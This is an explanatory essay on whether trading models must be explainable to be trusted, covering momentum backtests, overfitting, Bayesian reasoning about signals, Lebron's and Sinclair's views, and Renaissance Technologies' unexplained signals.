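# Must a predictive model be explainable to be trusted? Opaque trading systems and explained strategies

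## Trading edges, backtests and black boxes

Quantitative trading is the buying and selling of shares, bonds, currencies and other assets by rules that a computer applies to data. Each rule starts from a signal, a measurable quantity that a trader uses to predict a price change, such as last month's return or a company's debt. The trader hopes the signal gives an edge, meaning a reason to expect the trades to make money on average after costs. Edges are scarce because whenever one trader buys too cheaply, another has sold too cheaply and wants to avoid doing so again.

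Some traders believe that the owner of a profitable model should know why it works before trusting it. They think an explanation, meaning an account of why a signal or model predicts, separates an edge from a lucky streak. The trader and author Agustin Lebron makes it a rule that an edge must be explainable. Some academics in finance hold a similar belief. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) quotes a textbook by the economist John Cochrane, who calls understanding the economic sources of risk "the best hope" of finding predictors that hold up on new data. Those who disagree argue that good enough evidence of prediction is sufficient, and that traders who insist on reasons throw away signals that work. They usually cite Renaissance Technologies, whose Medallion fund traded on signals that its own researchers could not explain.

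### From an idea to live trading

Momentum is a convenient signal to follow from start to finish because it is simple and public, and researchers have argued about it for more than thirty years. It assumes that shares which have recently risen more than others will keep doing so for a while. Practitioners used it before most academics studied it. Jegadeesh and Titman (1993), in *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers*, noted that most of the mutual funds in an earlier sample tended to buy stocks that had risen over the previous quarter. Academics at the time were mostly studying the opposite strategy of buying past losers.

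Jegadeesh and Titman ran a backtest, a simulation of how a strategy would have done on past data. In the version they examined most closely, the strategy ranks stocks on the New York and American exchanges every month by their return over the previous six months and sorts them into ten equal groups. It buys the top tenth and sells the bottom tenth short, which means borrowing the shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has dropped. It holds both positions, together called a long-short portfolio, for six months. Between 1965 and 1989 the winners returned 1.74 per cent a month and the losers 0.79 per cent, so the portfolio earned the difference, 0.95 per cent a month. The short side alone lost money because the losers also rose. The portfolio's return depends on the gap between the two groups, so most of the market's overall movement cancels out.

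Whether 0.95 per cent a month is impressive depends on how much the monthly returns vary. The t-statistic divides an average by its standard error, which is roughly how far the average of a sample that size tends to be from the true average. Here the standard error was about 0.31 per cent and the t-statistic 3.07. Researchers conventionally call a t-statistic above about 2 significant, because a signal with no edge would produce one that far from zero, in either direction, only about 5 per cent of the time.

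Investors more often quote the Sharpe ratio: the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of returns, usually per year. (A long-short portfolio pays for its purchases with the proceeds of its short sales, so in a backtest there is no risk-free rate to subtract.) Working back from the t-statistic and the 300 months of data, the momentum portfolio made about 11.4 per cent a year with a volatility of about 18.6 per cent, a Sharpe ratio of 0.61. *Momentum Crashes*, a later study of a similar portfolio, puts the figure at 0.82 for the decades after the Second World War. The two measures are close relatives:

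t-statistic ≈ yearly Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

With 25 years of data, the t-statistic is 0.61 × 5, or about 3.1. A strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is 0.61 needs about eleven years of returns to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. If its returns follow a bell curve, it will lose money in roughly one year out of four, even when nothing is wrong with it.

A strategy should be judged on its post-sample return, which is what it earned after the period in which it was discovered. *Profitability of Momentum Strategies* (Jegadeesh and Titman, 1999) tested momentum on eight more years of prices. Past winners beat past losers by 1.01 per cent a month from 1990 to 1997, compared with 1.11 per cent in the original period by the same method. Other celebrated signals did much worse. Small firms outperformed large ones by an average of 0.53 per cent a month from 1965 to 1981, the year a well-known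 paper reported the effect, but the average difference was −0.09 per cent from 1982 to 1997. Momentum has lasted longer, and *Momentum* (Jegadeesh, 2022) reports a return of 10.87 per cent a year for US stocks from 1990 to 2021, with a t-statistic of 2.48.

The typical published signal falls between those two. McLean and Pontiff (*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, 2016) studied 97 signals and found that returns were 26 per cent lower outside the original sample and 58 per cent lower after publication. They treat the 26 per cent as an upper limit on the effect of luck in the original data, and attribute the remaining 32 points to investors who learned of the research and traded on it.

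Live trading also involves costs and risks that the simulation left out. Backtests typically assume no fees, trading costs or taxes, as the columnist Jason Zweig complained in 2009. The momentum portfolio revises a sixth of its holdings every month and has to borrow the shares it sells short. Many funds also trade with borrowed money, known as leverage, which multiplies both gains and losses. A fund with $100 of its own and $300 of borrowed money loses 40 per cent of its own capital when its holdings fall by 10 per cent, and all of it when they fall by 25 per cent.

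### Why a good backtest is weak evidence

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 worthless signals at the 5 per cent threshold. About 50 will pass. Each will have a respectable t-statistic and a rising profit chart, and the highest t-statistic will probably exceed momentum's 3.07. Searching many candidates and keeping those that did well in past data is called data mining. It can produce an overfitted model, which is one fitted to chance patterns that do not recur. The best remedy is to test on fresh data. If the researcher retests the 50 signals on new years and requires each to succeed in the same direction as before, only about one will pass.

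The 5 per cent is the share of worthless signals that pass the test. The share of passing signals that are worthless can be much higher. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 signals had a real edge and all 20 passed. About 49 of the other 980 would also pass, so about seven in ten of the 69 passing signals would be worthless.

The strength of a backtest depends on how many other backtests people ran, and usually nobody knows. Jegadeesh and Titman calculated how much this could matter for their own momentum result. In a single experiment, a t-statistic of 3.07 or more has a 0.11 per cent chance of arising by luck. If momentum was the best of 100 independent strategies that researchers had tried, the chance that the best would look that good by luck rises to about 10 per cent, and for the best of 650 it is about a half. Their 1993 paper also describes a case where the number of trials was known. In 1967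 Robert Levy reported large profits from buying stocks priced well above their 27-week average. He had examined 68 trading rules to find it, and when Jensen and Bennington tested the rule over mostly different years, it did no better than buying and holding. Commercial backtests rarely come with such a count. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that a fairly small number of trials is enough to produce high simulated performance, and points out that investors who don't know the number cannot judge how overfitted a proposal is.

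In the best-known illustration, which was a joke, Leinweber (1995), *Stupid Data Miner Tricks*, searched a United Nations CD-ROM of statistics from 140 countries for a match to the yearly closing level of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. Butter production in Bangladesh matched it with an R² of 0.75, meaning that a straight-line fit to the butter figures accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in the index over about a decade. Adding American butter and cheese raised the R² to 0.95, and adding both countries' sheep raised it to 0.99. Outside the fitted years the model was "a total crock". Leinweber recalled in the later book version, O'Reilly's *Stupid Data Miner Tricks*, that the research group had planned to use a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and mutates candidate formulas, but found that ordinary regression on enough data was sufficient.

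Leinweber then dropped the sheep data and used only the year as an input. A ninth-degree polynomial can fit any ten yearly values exactly, so his matched every closing level from 1983 to 1992. Its forecast for the end of 1993 was minus 64,311, but the index finished in the mid-400s. Refitting the model with 1993 included gave a forecast of 82,931 for 1994.

Nobody would have traded on the butter model. But Leinweber also points out that a model relating stock prices to interest rates, economic growth and housing starts might have equally good statistics and make no more sense, yet sound far more plausible. Requiring a plausible reason would rule out the butter model but not this one.

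Commercially sold strategies have also performed worse live than in backtests. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared backtested and live results for 215 commercially promoted strategies and found a median fall of 73 per cent in the Sharpe ratio, according to the abstract in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016). A team at Quantopian, a platform on which users wrote and backtested their own trading algorithms, studied 888 of them with at least six months of later data. Backtest measures such as the Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 per cent of the variation in later performance (R² < 0.025), according to the abstract in Quantpedia's *Quantopian’s Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms*.

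### Stories and tested mechanisms

There are many explanations for momentum, but until someone tests them they are only stories. Investors may be slow to take in news, or they may get carried away by rising prices. Winners may also be riskier, so that the extra return is pay for bearing the risk. All of these explanations fit the original backtest, so the backtest is not evidence for one over another. To test one, someone has to find a case where it predicts something different from its rivals and check which prediction holds.

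Jegadeesh and Titman looked at what happened to the winners and losers after the trade was over. If investors are only slow to react to news, the gap in returns should fall to zero once prices catch up. If investors overshoot, the losers should later beat the winners. Conrad and Kaul had proposed that the winners were stocks with permanently higher average returns, in which case they should keep winning. In the data for 1965 to 1997, the losers came out ahead over the second to fifth years, which counts heavily against Conrad and Kaul's explanation and favours overshooting. But the reversal appeared only in the fourth and fifth years, and it almost disappeared in the half of the sample after 1981, although momentum was as profitable as before, so Jegadeesh and Titman were right to advise caution.

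A different test addressed the claim that momentum profits are compensation for risk. Such compensation should build up evenly over time, whereas profits from mistaken expectations should be concentrated around earnings announcements, when investors find out they were wrong. Jegadeesh reports that in the first month after stocks were sorted, winners beat losers by 0.80 per cent in the three days around an earnings announcement, compared with 0.91 per cent over the whole month. The losers were also the riskier stocks by conventional measures. These results don't establish which mistake investors make, but they give a momentum trader something to check besides profit, since the pattern around announcements could fade before, or without, a run of losses.

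### Inscrutable and secret models

People call a trading model a black box when it is inscrutable, secret or both. A model is inscrutable if even its operators cannot explain how it works, and secret if outsiders are not allowed to look inside it, though its operators may understand it. A fund that ran the momentum rule with its own private cut-offs would have a secret model that its operators could explain. If a neural network's makers publish its code and all of its millions of numerical settings, it is not secret, but still nobody can summarise how it works. A fund that trades on a neural network it keeps private has a model that is both secret and inscrutable.

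People can understand how a model works without knowing why its predictions succeed. The 1993 momentum rule is public and can be stated in a few sentences, yet economists still disagree about why it makes money.

### Who has to trust, and with what

Three parties may have to decide whether to trust a model, and they see different amounts of it. The operator has the code and the data, and may know how many variants the research team discarded. An outside investor usually has a track record and a sales presentation, so a rule the operator understands completely can be as opaque to the investor as a neural network. A supervisor, such as a regulator, can often demand documents that an investor cannot, but is concerned instead with how a failure would affect clients and other firms.

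For investors, trust means deciding how much money to commit, including how much leverage to use, and whether to keep going during losses. The second decision is harder. A losing year may be bad luck that had a one-in-four chance of happening, or the edge may have gone, or there may never have been one, and an investor can't tell which from the account balance. The losses can also be far worse than a bell curve would suggest. In July and August 1932 the past losers that a momentum trader would have sold short returned 232 per cent, while the past winners returned 32 per cent.

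Traders faced the second decision again in 2026. Momentum had its worst drawdown in four years in July, Bu Shuqing reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A Bank of America basket of US momentum stocks then jumped 8.9 per cent in three days, so anyone who gave up at the bottom missed that gain. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds turn bearish on momentum stocks as AI selloff deepens* reported that by late November hedge funds had, on balance, turned against momentum stocks for the first time since April 2025 and were cutting leverage as their losses grew. JPMorgan pointed out that heavy hedge-fund selling in a falling market had historically come before a rebound within a month or so, but this time the rebound had not arrived.

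## Lebron's rule that an edge must be explainable

Agustin Lebron started as a trader and researcher at Jane Street, a large trading firm. He now runs the consulting firm Essilen Research, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Agustin Lebron*. The fifth of the eleven laws in his book *The Laws of Trading* (2019) is about edge. A reader's review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten (2023) quotes two versions of this law. In one, a trader who can't explain an edge in five minutes doesn't "have a very good one". In the other, an edge's long-run profits are inversely proportional to the time needed to explain it.

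Lebron expects edges with simple reasons behind them to outlast those with complicated ones, but he presumably didn't mean the second version as a formula. Read literally, it implies that an edge that takes ten minutes to explain earns half as much as one that takes five, and that an inscrutable model earns nothing. The reviewer complains that Lebron dismisses black-box strategies without much discussion of their merits.

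The law rests on an axiom from Lebron's book, which Jubin quotes in *Agustin Lebron, The Laws Of Trading*. A trader with an edge understands some fact about the world and can act on it, while the marginal participant doesn't understand it or can't act on it. For a buyer, the marginal participant is roughly the seller with the lowest asking price. That seller is probably good at the job, because in a mature market most of the bad traders have left or trade very little. So anyone who claims an edge is claiming to know or do something that a skilled professional doesn't, and it seems fair to ask what it is.

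Some edges are easy to explain. Before founding the crypto exchange FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried made money from the difference between Bitcoin prices on Japanese and American exchanges. According to the reviewer, the hard part was opening a Japanese bank account, moving money between the countries and having people stand in line at banks for hours every day. His edge was that other traders couldn't act on the price gap or couldn't be bothered to, which is the second half of Lebron's axiom.

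Lebron also holds that edges are expressed in stories, meaning that a trader needs a clear mental picture of why the trade works and that linear algebra alone is not enough. His word "story" covers both tested explanations and ones that merely sound right, and most of the problems with his rule come from not distinguishing the two.

### Generative and phenomenological models

Lebron sees a model as a tool for expressing an edge, and he distinguishes two kinds of model. A generative model starts from a view of how some part of the world works and fits the data into that view. A phenomenological model only describes a regularity observed in the data.

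An idea from Euan Sinclair, an options trader and author, illustrates the difference. In *hard earned trading wisdom*, Kris quotes an April 2026 interview in which Sinclair suggests that bond prices move at the end of the month because many funds keep 60 per cent of their money in shares and 40 per cent in bonds. Suppose a fund has $60 million in shares and $40 million in bonds, and the shares rise by 10 per cent while the bonds stay flat. The fund now has $66 million in shares out of $106 million. To get back to 60 per cent, it has to sell $2.4 million of shares and buy bonds with the money. A generative model would estimate the value of bonds that all such funds need to buy and predict bond prices from that. A phenomenological model might just record that bonds have tended to rise in the last few days of the month.

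In most months the two models could lead to the same trade. But after a month in which bonds did better than shares, the funds have to sell bonds, so the generative model would predict a fall, while a trader following the calendar rule would still buy. Sinclair proposes testing such predictions by checking whether the effect appears where the hypothesis predicts it and is absent elsewhere. If bonds rise just as reliably in the second week of the month, rebalancing is probably not the cause.

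Lebron considers both kinds of model dangerous. Jubin explains that the user of a generative model can easily mistake the model for reality, while the user of a phenomenological model struggles to know when the regularity will end. Traders can also end it themselves. If enough of them learn about month-end buying, they will buy bonds a few days early, and someone who follows the old calendar rule will buy after the price has risen.

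A phenomenological model can be transparent. The owner of the calendar rule knows exactly what it does, but under Lebron's law the rule would be suspect until someone explained why it works.

### How far an explanation filters out luck

Lebron warns against data mining. Requiring an explanation helps with this problem if real signals are easier to explain than worthless ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows by how much:

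share of passing signals that are real = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

The prior is the share of candidate signals that are real, before any test. The power is the share of real signals that pass the test, and the false-positive rate is the share of worthless ones that pass. The earlier example had 1,000 candidates, a prior of 2 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. If the power is 80 per cent instead of 100, 16 of the 20 real signals pass, along with the same 49 worthless ones, so about 25 per cent of the signals that pass are real.

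Now suppose the researcher tests only signals that come with a good explanation, and 20 per cent of those are real. Out of 1,000 such signals, 160 real ones and 40 worthless ones pass, so 80 per cent of the passing signals are real. A signal could have the same backtest and t-statistic in both cases.

The 20 per cent is hard to justify. A good explanation raises the prior from 2 to 20 per cent only if real signals are about twelve times as likely as worthless ones to have one. This would be true if researchers could find good explanations for 15 of the 20 real signals among the original 1,000 candidates, but for only 60 of the 980 worthless ones, or about 6 per cent. The table keeps the 15 fixed and varies the share of worthless signals with good explanations.

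| Worthless signals that have an explanation | Real signals that pass | Worthless signals that pass | Share of passing signals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation required | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 6% | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| 25% | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| 75% | 12 | 37 | 25% |

In the last row, people can explain worthless signals as easily as real ones, so requiring an explanation brings no gain. It even does some harm, because the researcher discards four real signals that would have passed and has no more reason to trust the rest.

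Which row is closest to real life depends a lot on when the researcher comes up with the explanation. Sinclair's example is a claim, popular a few years ago, that gold goes up on Fridays. The t-statistics looked good, and people said the reason was that fund managers move into gold because they are scared of holding risky assets over the weekend. Sinclair asked to meet one such manager running hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and says nobody has ever found one. People who have already seen a good chart can usually think of a reason for it, and language models can now write hundreds of such reasons.

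Sinclair therefore wants traders to start with something they already believe and look at the numbers last. He adds that a trader who has looked at a set of data can never use it as a fresh test again. If a trend-following system fails on the S&P 500 and the trader then tries the opposite system on the same prices, the first failure has influenced the second test.

An explanation can also show that two backtests test the same thing. Sinclair describes traders who sold one type of option position on Mondays, held it all week and lost money, then found that selling a similar position on Tuesday and closing it on Thursday would have made money. Both positions pay the seller for taking on the risk of large price moves. If that payment is the edge, it shouldn't depend much on the day of the week, so the traders have probably just found a lucky entry point, which they couldn't tell from the second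 backtest alone.

Testing signals on new data can weed out worthless ones better than asking for explanations. If the researcher retests the 65 passing signals on new years of data instead, requiring the same direction and threshold, about 13 of the 16 real signals pass again, but only about one of the 49 worthless ones does. Roughly 91 per cent of the signals that pass both tests are then real, compared with 80 per cent under the optimistic assumptions about explanations. But collecting enough new data can take a long time. A signal with momentum's Sharpe ratio of 0.61 needs about 21 years of returns to have an 80 per cent chance of passing, while a firm whose positions last minutes can collect thousands of new trades in a few weeks. Lebron's rule should therefore matter most to people who trade slowly and least to fast trading firms, where one might expect to find the most opaque models.

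### Who is on the other side

An explanation also matters because every trade has a counterparty, and a trader who can't say why the counterparty is willing to lose money may be the one losing it. An article on the website of the broker Interactive Brokers describes the hard part as asking "Who would pay me to take this trade, and why?" Robot Wealth, a site that teaches trading, applies this to mean reversion, the tendency of prices to come back after a large move. It argues that the edge is the reason for the move rather than mean reversion itself. For example, an investor may have had to sell because a lender demanded cash, or an index fund may have had to buy a stock at any price.

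Lebron's book has an example of how much a counterparty's behaviour can matter. A market maker uses a model to value shares in a South African mining company at 54.35 rand. Before he starts trading, he sees that the only other market maker, Jo, is offering 2,000 shares at 54.00. This looks like a bargain, but Jo is good at her job and may know something he doesn't. He infers from the midpoint of her buying and selling prices that she values the shares at about 53.75. Her prices are two and a half times as far apart as the ones he planned to quote, so he gives her estimate 40 per cent of the weight of his own and lowers his valuation to 54.18. He buys 1,000 shares at 54.00.

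Jo withdraws her offer for a few minutes, then comes back offering 10,000 shares at 54.05. She now knows that someone disagrees with her, yet she wants to sell five times as many shares as before, so the buyer has probably made a bad trade. If she had come back with much higher prices, he would have learned that she took his opinion seriously, and would have wished he had bought all 2,000 shares.

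This is adverse selection, in which a trader can trade most easily when the other side is better informed. It can make a model unprofitable even if the model is right on average. Competitors often see the real bargains too and buy them first, but they leave the whole trade to the model's owner when the model is wrong.

Knowing the counterparty can solve this. In Young Cho, who leads much of Jane Street's machine learning work, gives an example in *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025), an episode of the firm's podcast, Signals and Threads. On an anonymous exchange, a market maker facing a long run of buy orders can't tell how many more are coming or whether the buyer knows something it doesn't, so it trades more cautiously. If it knows the buyer is a pension fund making its routine quarterly adjustment, it can offer a better price, and both sides gain financially from the explanation.

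But Lebron's axiom is stricter than it needs to be. A trade can be profitable only if other traders are missing some fact or can't use it. The firm's trades have to fit that fact, but nobody at the firm has to understand it. A neural network trained on prices might learn to recognise the pattern that forced selling leaves and buy after it, without its operators ever finding out. The forced sellers would still be the counterparty. So operators who can't name the counterparty have good reason to worry about adverse selection and to start with small trades, but their ignorance doesn't show that the edge is absent.

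### When to expect the edge to end

A trader who knows why an edge exists has some idea of what would end it. The month-end bond trade should weaken if large funds start rebalancing on random days. A trader who knows the trade depends on that rebalancing could notice the change before losing any money, whereas one who knows only the calendar rule would find out through losses.

Sinclair divides edges into inefficiencies and risk premia, and expects risk premia to last longer. An inefficiency is a mistake in prices, such as two options that should cost the same but don't quite. Competition drives the profit from these towards zero, as it has over the past 30 years for firms making markets in options on shares. A risk premium is a payment for bearing a risk that others want to shed. People who buy insurance know that on average they will pay more than they get back, and they buy it anyway,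 so the seller's profit can survive even when everybody understands it. Lebron's law raises the worry that rivals will quickly copy any edge that can be explained in five minutes, but when the edge is a risk premium, many of them won't want to take the risk.

Cho makes a related point about sudden changes, such as the start of a global pandemic. If a firm has a simple model and understands why the effect exists, its traders may have a good idea of which way the model should change, and may even be confident enough to adjust some of its coefficients by hand. Cho says this gets harder as models become more complex. Yet Jane Street, Lebron's former employer, has moved from simple linear regressions towards deep neural networks. It apparently thinks the extra predictive power is worth some loss of understanding, at least where it has a lot of data.

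But a trader who explains an edge wrongly may watch for the wrong signs that it has stopped working. For example, a trader who attributed momentum profits to prices overshooting, and watched for the later reversal as proof that the edge still worked, could have given up after 1981, when the reversal almost disappeared but the profits continued.

### Holding on during losses

Explanations also affect how traders behave when they are losing money. Sinclair's favourite example is futures on the VIX, an index of the US stock market volatility implied by option prices. The futures usually cost more than the index and drift down towards it as expiry approaches, so a trader can profit by selling them. The gap can be worth 100 per cent a year on paper, though Sinclair says nobody will earn that much. His explanation is that the seller is insuring other investors against a panic. When the VIX jumps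 from 18 to 30, as he says it had a couple of weeks before the interview, the seller suffers a painful loss.

That loss is what the explanation predicts, so it isn't much of a reason to quit. Steady losses in a calm market would be far more worrying. In both cases, an operator without an explanation sees only that the account is down.

The account balance gives some evidence of whether a strategy has an edge, and Bayes' rule shows how the operator's earlier confidence should affect the response to it. Suppose a strategy either has a Sharpe ratio of 0.61 or has no edge at all. It would lose money in about 27 per cent of years with the edge and in about half without it. An operator who starts out 80 per cent sure that the edge is real should still be about 68 per cent sure after one losing year, and about 39 per cent sure after three in a row. An operator who starts out 25 per cent sure should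 be about 15 per cent sure after one losing year. Two people with the same returns can therefore rationally make opposite decisions if one of them has a good explanation for the edge, and so had more reason to believe in it from the start.

Similarly, Sinclair might put 40 per cent of a portfolio into a trade he strongly believes in and only 20 per cent into another whose statistics are just as good. He has also run fully systematic strategies, and says the losses hurt just as much, contrary to the common idea that following a computer's rules makes them easier to bear.

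All of this depends on whether the explanation justifies the extra confidence. A trader who believes a false explanation will stay in a losing strategy just as long as one who believes a true explanation, and probably with more money at stake.

### Two objections and the best replies

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer doubts that an edge needs a mental representation. The way AI companies are making progress suggests there are other paths to intelligence, and the reviewer guesses that some of Renaissance's models have no story behind them. The firm is so secretive that the reviewer could only guess, but people who worked there have said much the same, as the next section describes. One long-lived, profitable and unexplained signal is enough to refute Lebron's law as a universal claim.

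A commenter on Astral Codex Ten replied that firms like Renaissance make the law true for everyone else. If an edge is only linear algebra, the commenter argued, Renaissance's founder Jim Simons and his "quant army" found it years ago, and anyone with fewer resources needs a reason why it is still there. The law is much more plausible when read this way, as advice about competition. But the commenter also concedes the reviewer's point about Renaissance itself. The commenter gives no evidence that the big firms have found all the purely statistical edges, and those firms have presumably looked for explainable ones too. A smaller trader therefore needs an explanation of why the big firms have left a particular edge alone, perhaps because it is too small for them or too much trouble, as with the queues at Japanese banks.

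As for AI, a defender of Lebron can argue that it is unusually hard to learn from data alone in trading. Cho says that researchers in finance often have very little data and a lot of noise, and the market changes as people trade on what they have learned. This is a good reply for strategies that make a few large bets a year, but a weaker one for strategies that make thousands of small bets a day.

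In an interview released by Real Vision (2022), Sinclair challenges Lebron in person on his belief that "edge is a story". But Sinclair also wants traders to explain their ideas. In *Finding Edges*, Sinclair (2025) tells them to give a one-sentence reason why an idea might work, which is stricter than Lebron's five minutes. He writes that "I provide liquidity when markets are distressed" could be convincing, while "I have a 4-layer neural net" is not.

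In another interview, summarized in Amberdata's *euan sinclair on volatility risk management and trading psychology*, Sinclair describes an edge as a real phenomenon that exists independently of anyone's model of it. On this view, an edge can exist without a story, or with a wrong one. Lebron's best reply is that his axiom also begins with a fact about the world, and that the story is only the trader's understanding of that fact. If so, the two men's views are close, and they differ on how much checking a story needs before anyone bets on it.

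Sinclair rates his belief in an effect from zero, for patterns read in price charts, to ten, for a well-established effect like the one in VIX futures. He gives the Friday effect in gold a three because its explanation could be true but nobody has found the fund managers it describes. That explanation takes about ten seconds to give, so it would easily pass Lebron's five-minute test.

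## Renaissance Technologies and signals without an explanation

The usual counterexample to Lebron's law is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician and former codebreaker Jim Simons founded in 1982. Medallion made more than $100 billion in trading profits between 1988 and 2018, and people who worked on it say they couldn't explain many of its signals. Most of what outsiders know about the fund comes from a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. The notes in Novel Investor's *The Man Who Solved the Market by Gregory Zuckerman* and A Wealth of Common Sense's *Non-Intuitive Lessons From the Man Who Solved the Market* quote the relevant passages.

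### How the firm came to accept unexplained signals

In 1978 Simons set up a firm to trade currencies, using a crude model and a lot of instinct. The firm made millions, then lost heavily when it moved into bonds and commodities. Simons wanted a system that would make money while he slept. His colleague Sandor Strauss collected and cleaned historical prices until the firm had better data than almost anyone else, and the researchers used it to test whatever signals they could find, including sunspots and the phases of the moon. Most failed. The mathematician René Carmona then suggested that, instead of writing the equations by hand, the researchers let a program learn from the data and propose trades. This worked, but nobody knew why the program chose the trades it did.

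Medallion opened in 1988. As computers improved, its researchers cut the trading day into five-minute slices and found patterns in morning trading that predicted afternoon trading. They added a signal if its p-value was below 0.01, even when they couldn't see why it worked. The p-value is the chance that a worthless signal would do at least as well by luck. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidate signals, of which 20 are real, this threshold would let through about 10 worthless signals instead of 49. If 16 real ones also pass, about 62 per cent of the signals that pass are real.

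Renaissance eventually settled on three steps. Researchers looked for an odd pattern in past prices, checked that it was significant and consistent over time, and then asked whether there was a reasonable explanation. By 1997, more than half of the signals they were finding were ones they couldn't fully understand. They traded these anyway unless a signal was completely nonsensical, according to Novel Investor.

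Renaissance also had a reason to distrust other people's explanations. Someone at the firm once bought five times as many wheat contracts as intended, which pushed up the price. The next day analysts and journalists attributed the rise to a poor harvest.

### What the staff could explain

Renaissance did have a general explanation for its profits. Its main strategy in shares was to bet that prices would come back after an unusual move, and for more than a decade other signals were only minor additions. One employee said the firm made money from people's reactions to price moves. Kresimir Penavic, a researcher there, said the models were modelling human behaviour, which is most predictable when people are under stress. A Wealth of Common Sense quotes Simons suggesting that the firm's counterparties were mostly other speculators who traded often, such as a hedge fund manager repeatedly guessing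 the direction of French bonds.

Medallion is therefore weaker evidence than people often assume that a model can be trusted without an explanation. Zuckerman's "more than half" refers to newly discovered signals, and an unexplained signal may have earned much less than a reversal trade that everyone at the firm understood. Nobody outside Renaissance knows how much of the profit came from each kind of signal.

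Simons also insisted on a single trading system, with every line of its code open to all the staff, so they could see how a signal worked even if they didn't know why it predicted prices. But a senior employee told Zuckerman that the firm couldn't explain any single bet by saying that it expected a stock to go up or down, because each bet depended on all the others, on the fund's risks and costs, and on what the fund expected to do next. For example, the system might sell a stock that it expected to rise slightly, because it already held too many similar ones.

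### Mercer's argument

Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, thought the best signals should be hard to explain. He told Sebastian Mallaby, author of the hedge fund history *More Money Than God*, that the signals the firm had traded continuously for fifteen years "make no sense". He argued that if they had made sense, someone else would have found them. RealClearMarkets' *God and Renaissance Technologies' Black Box* quotes the passage. Peter Brown, who also became co-chief executive, similarly told Zuckerman that other traders would long ago have used up any strong signal that made a lot of sense.

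The argument is sound within limits. Suppose there are 100 real signals, and traders can explain 80 of them. If competition destroys nine in ten of the explainable signals but only one in ten of the rest, 8 explainable and 18 unexplained signals survive. Most of the surviving signals then have no explanation, although traders could explain most of the original 100. But this doesn't make an unexplained signal likely to be real, because there may be thousands of worthless ones for each of the 18. The argument is also weaker for risk premia.

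Mercer seems to have seen the first problem. He said that if somebody brought him a theory about how the phases of Venus influence markets, he would want a lot of evidence. We can estimate how much with Bayes' rule. Suppose one in a thousand theories as odd as this is true. With a p-value threshold of 0.01 and the same 80 per cent power, only about 7 per cent of those that pass would be true. To bring that share back to 62 per cent, the threshold has to fall to about 0.0005, which means a t-statistic of about 3.5 instead of 2.6.

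Keeping the same statistical power at that threshold takes about 60 per cent more data. For a signal with momentum's Sharpe ratio of 0.61, that means 50 years of returns instead of 31, which is impractical. A signal with a Sharpe ratio of 3 would need about 25 months instead of 16. So a firm with fast, reliable signals can realistically consider strange ones, provided it counts how many it has tried.

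Scott Locklin, another commentator in the argument RealClearMarkets describes, said that trading on a relationship nobody understands is "how you lose all your money in two weeks". He thought the scientists at Renaissance were trained to tell real correlations from spurious ones. They may well have been, but they could do that with statistics and fresh data without knowing what caused the correlation.

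### The contrast with D. E. Shaw

Asked in the same column whether Renaissance really traded without explanations, Mallaby said that it did, and that this set it apart from D. E. Shaw, a rival firm that David Shaw, a former computer science professor, started in 1988. This implies that D. E. Shaw wanted an explanation first. Mallaby added that Renaissance was more comfortable when it had an intuitive explanation, because this reduced the danger of overfitting. Robert Frey of Renaissance had gone further, telling a newspaper that a signal "can't just be statistically valid".

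By 2019 the contrast was less clear. According to the Financial Times' *DE Shaw inside Manhattan's Silicon Valley hedge fund* (2019), D. E. Shaw ran some strategies so complex or fast that they were almost beyond human understanding. The firm looked for patterns too faint for other firms to have exploited, collected as many as it could and traded each until it stopped working, which sounds a lot like Renaissance. But its executives said they often overruled their algorithms with common sense. They cut their exposure to Russian shares after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and to Volkswagen after its emissions scandal the next year.

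An executive can overrule a model in this way without an explanation of its signals, as long as they know that something has happened which isn't in the model's data. D. E. Shaw's approach has also been profitable. Its main fund returned over 11 per cent after fees in 2018 and hadn't had a losing year in the past decade. That return is far below Medallion's, but the two funds differ in size, speed and leverage, so we can't infer much from the gap about whether asking for explanations lowers returns.

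### Cornell's puzzle and Calvello's reply

Zuckerman puts Medallion's average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66 per cent a year before fees and 39 per cent after them. *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) reports that Bradford Cornell, an emeritus finance professor at UCLA, was "dumbfounded" by these figures. Medallion had no losing year before fees. Cornell checked whether the returns could be compensation for known risks and found no convincing explanation. He calculated that $100 growing at Medallion's rate would have become almost $400 million, compared with $1,910 in the US stock market. Even an investor who knew in advance which months would be bad for shares, and held Treasury bills in those months, would have ended up with $331,288.

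Nobody could have turned $100 into $400 million this way, because the fund paid out most of its profits. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, point out that by the same calculation the fund's initial $20 million would have grown to $78 trillion. They propose a different estimate, in which the $20 million grows by the profits the fund actually made, reduced in years when new money came in. This gives 31.8 per cent a year before fees.

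Guo and Liu assume that profits earn nothing after the fund pays them out. In 2018 Medallion made $7.6 billion on $10 billion of capital, a return of 76 per cent. Guo and Liu put the return at 7.9 per cent because they divide the profit by $96 billion, the total of the original investment and its past profits by then. Their figure is a useful correction to stories about turning $100 into a fortune, but the yearly returns are a better guide to how well the signals worked.

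Luck is also a very poor explanation for the yearly returns in the table, which average 66 per cent with a standard deviation of about 32 points. Over 31 years, that gives a t-statistic of about 11.6, far too high to be the best result among even millions of funds with no edge.

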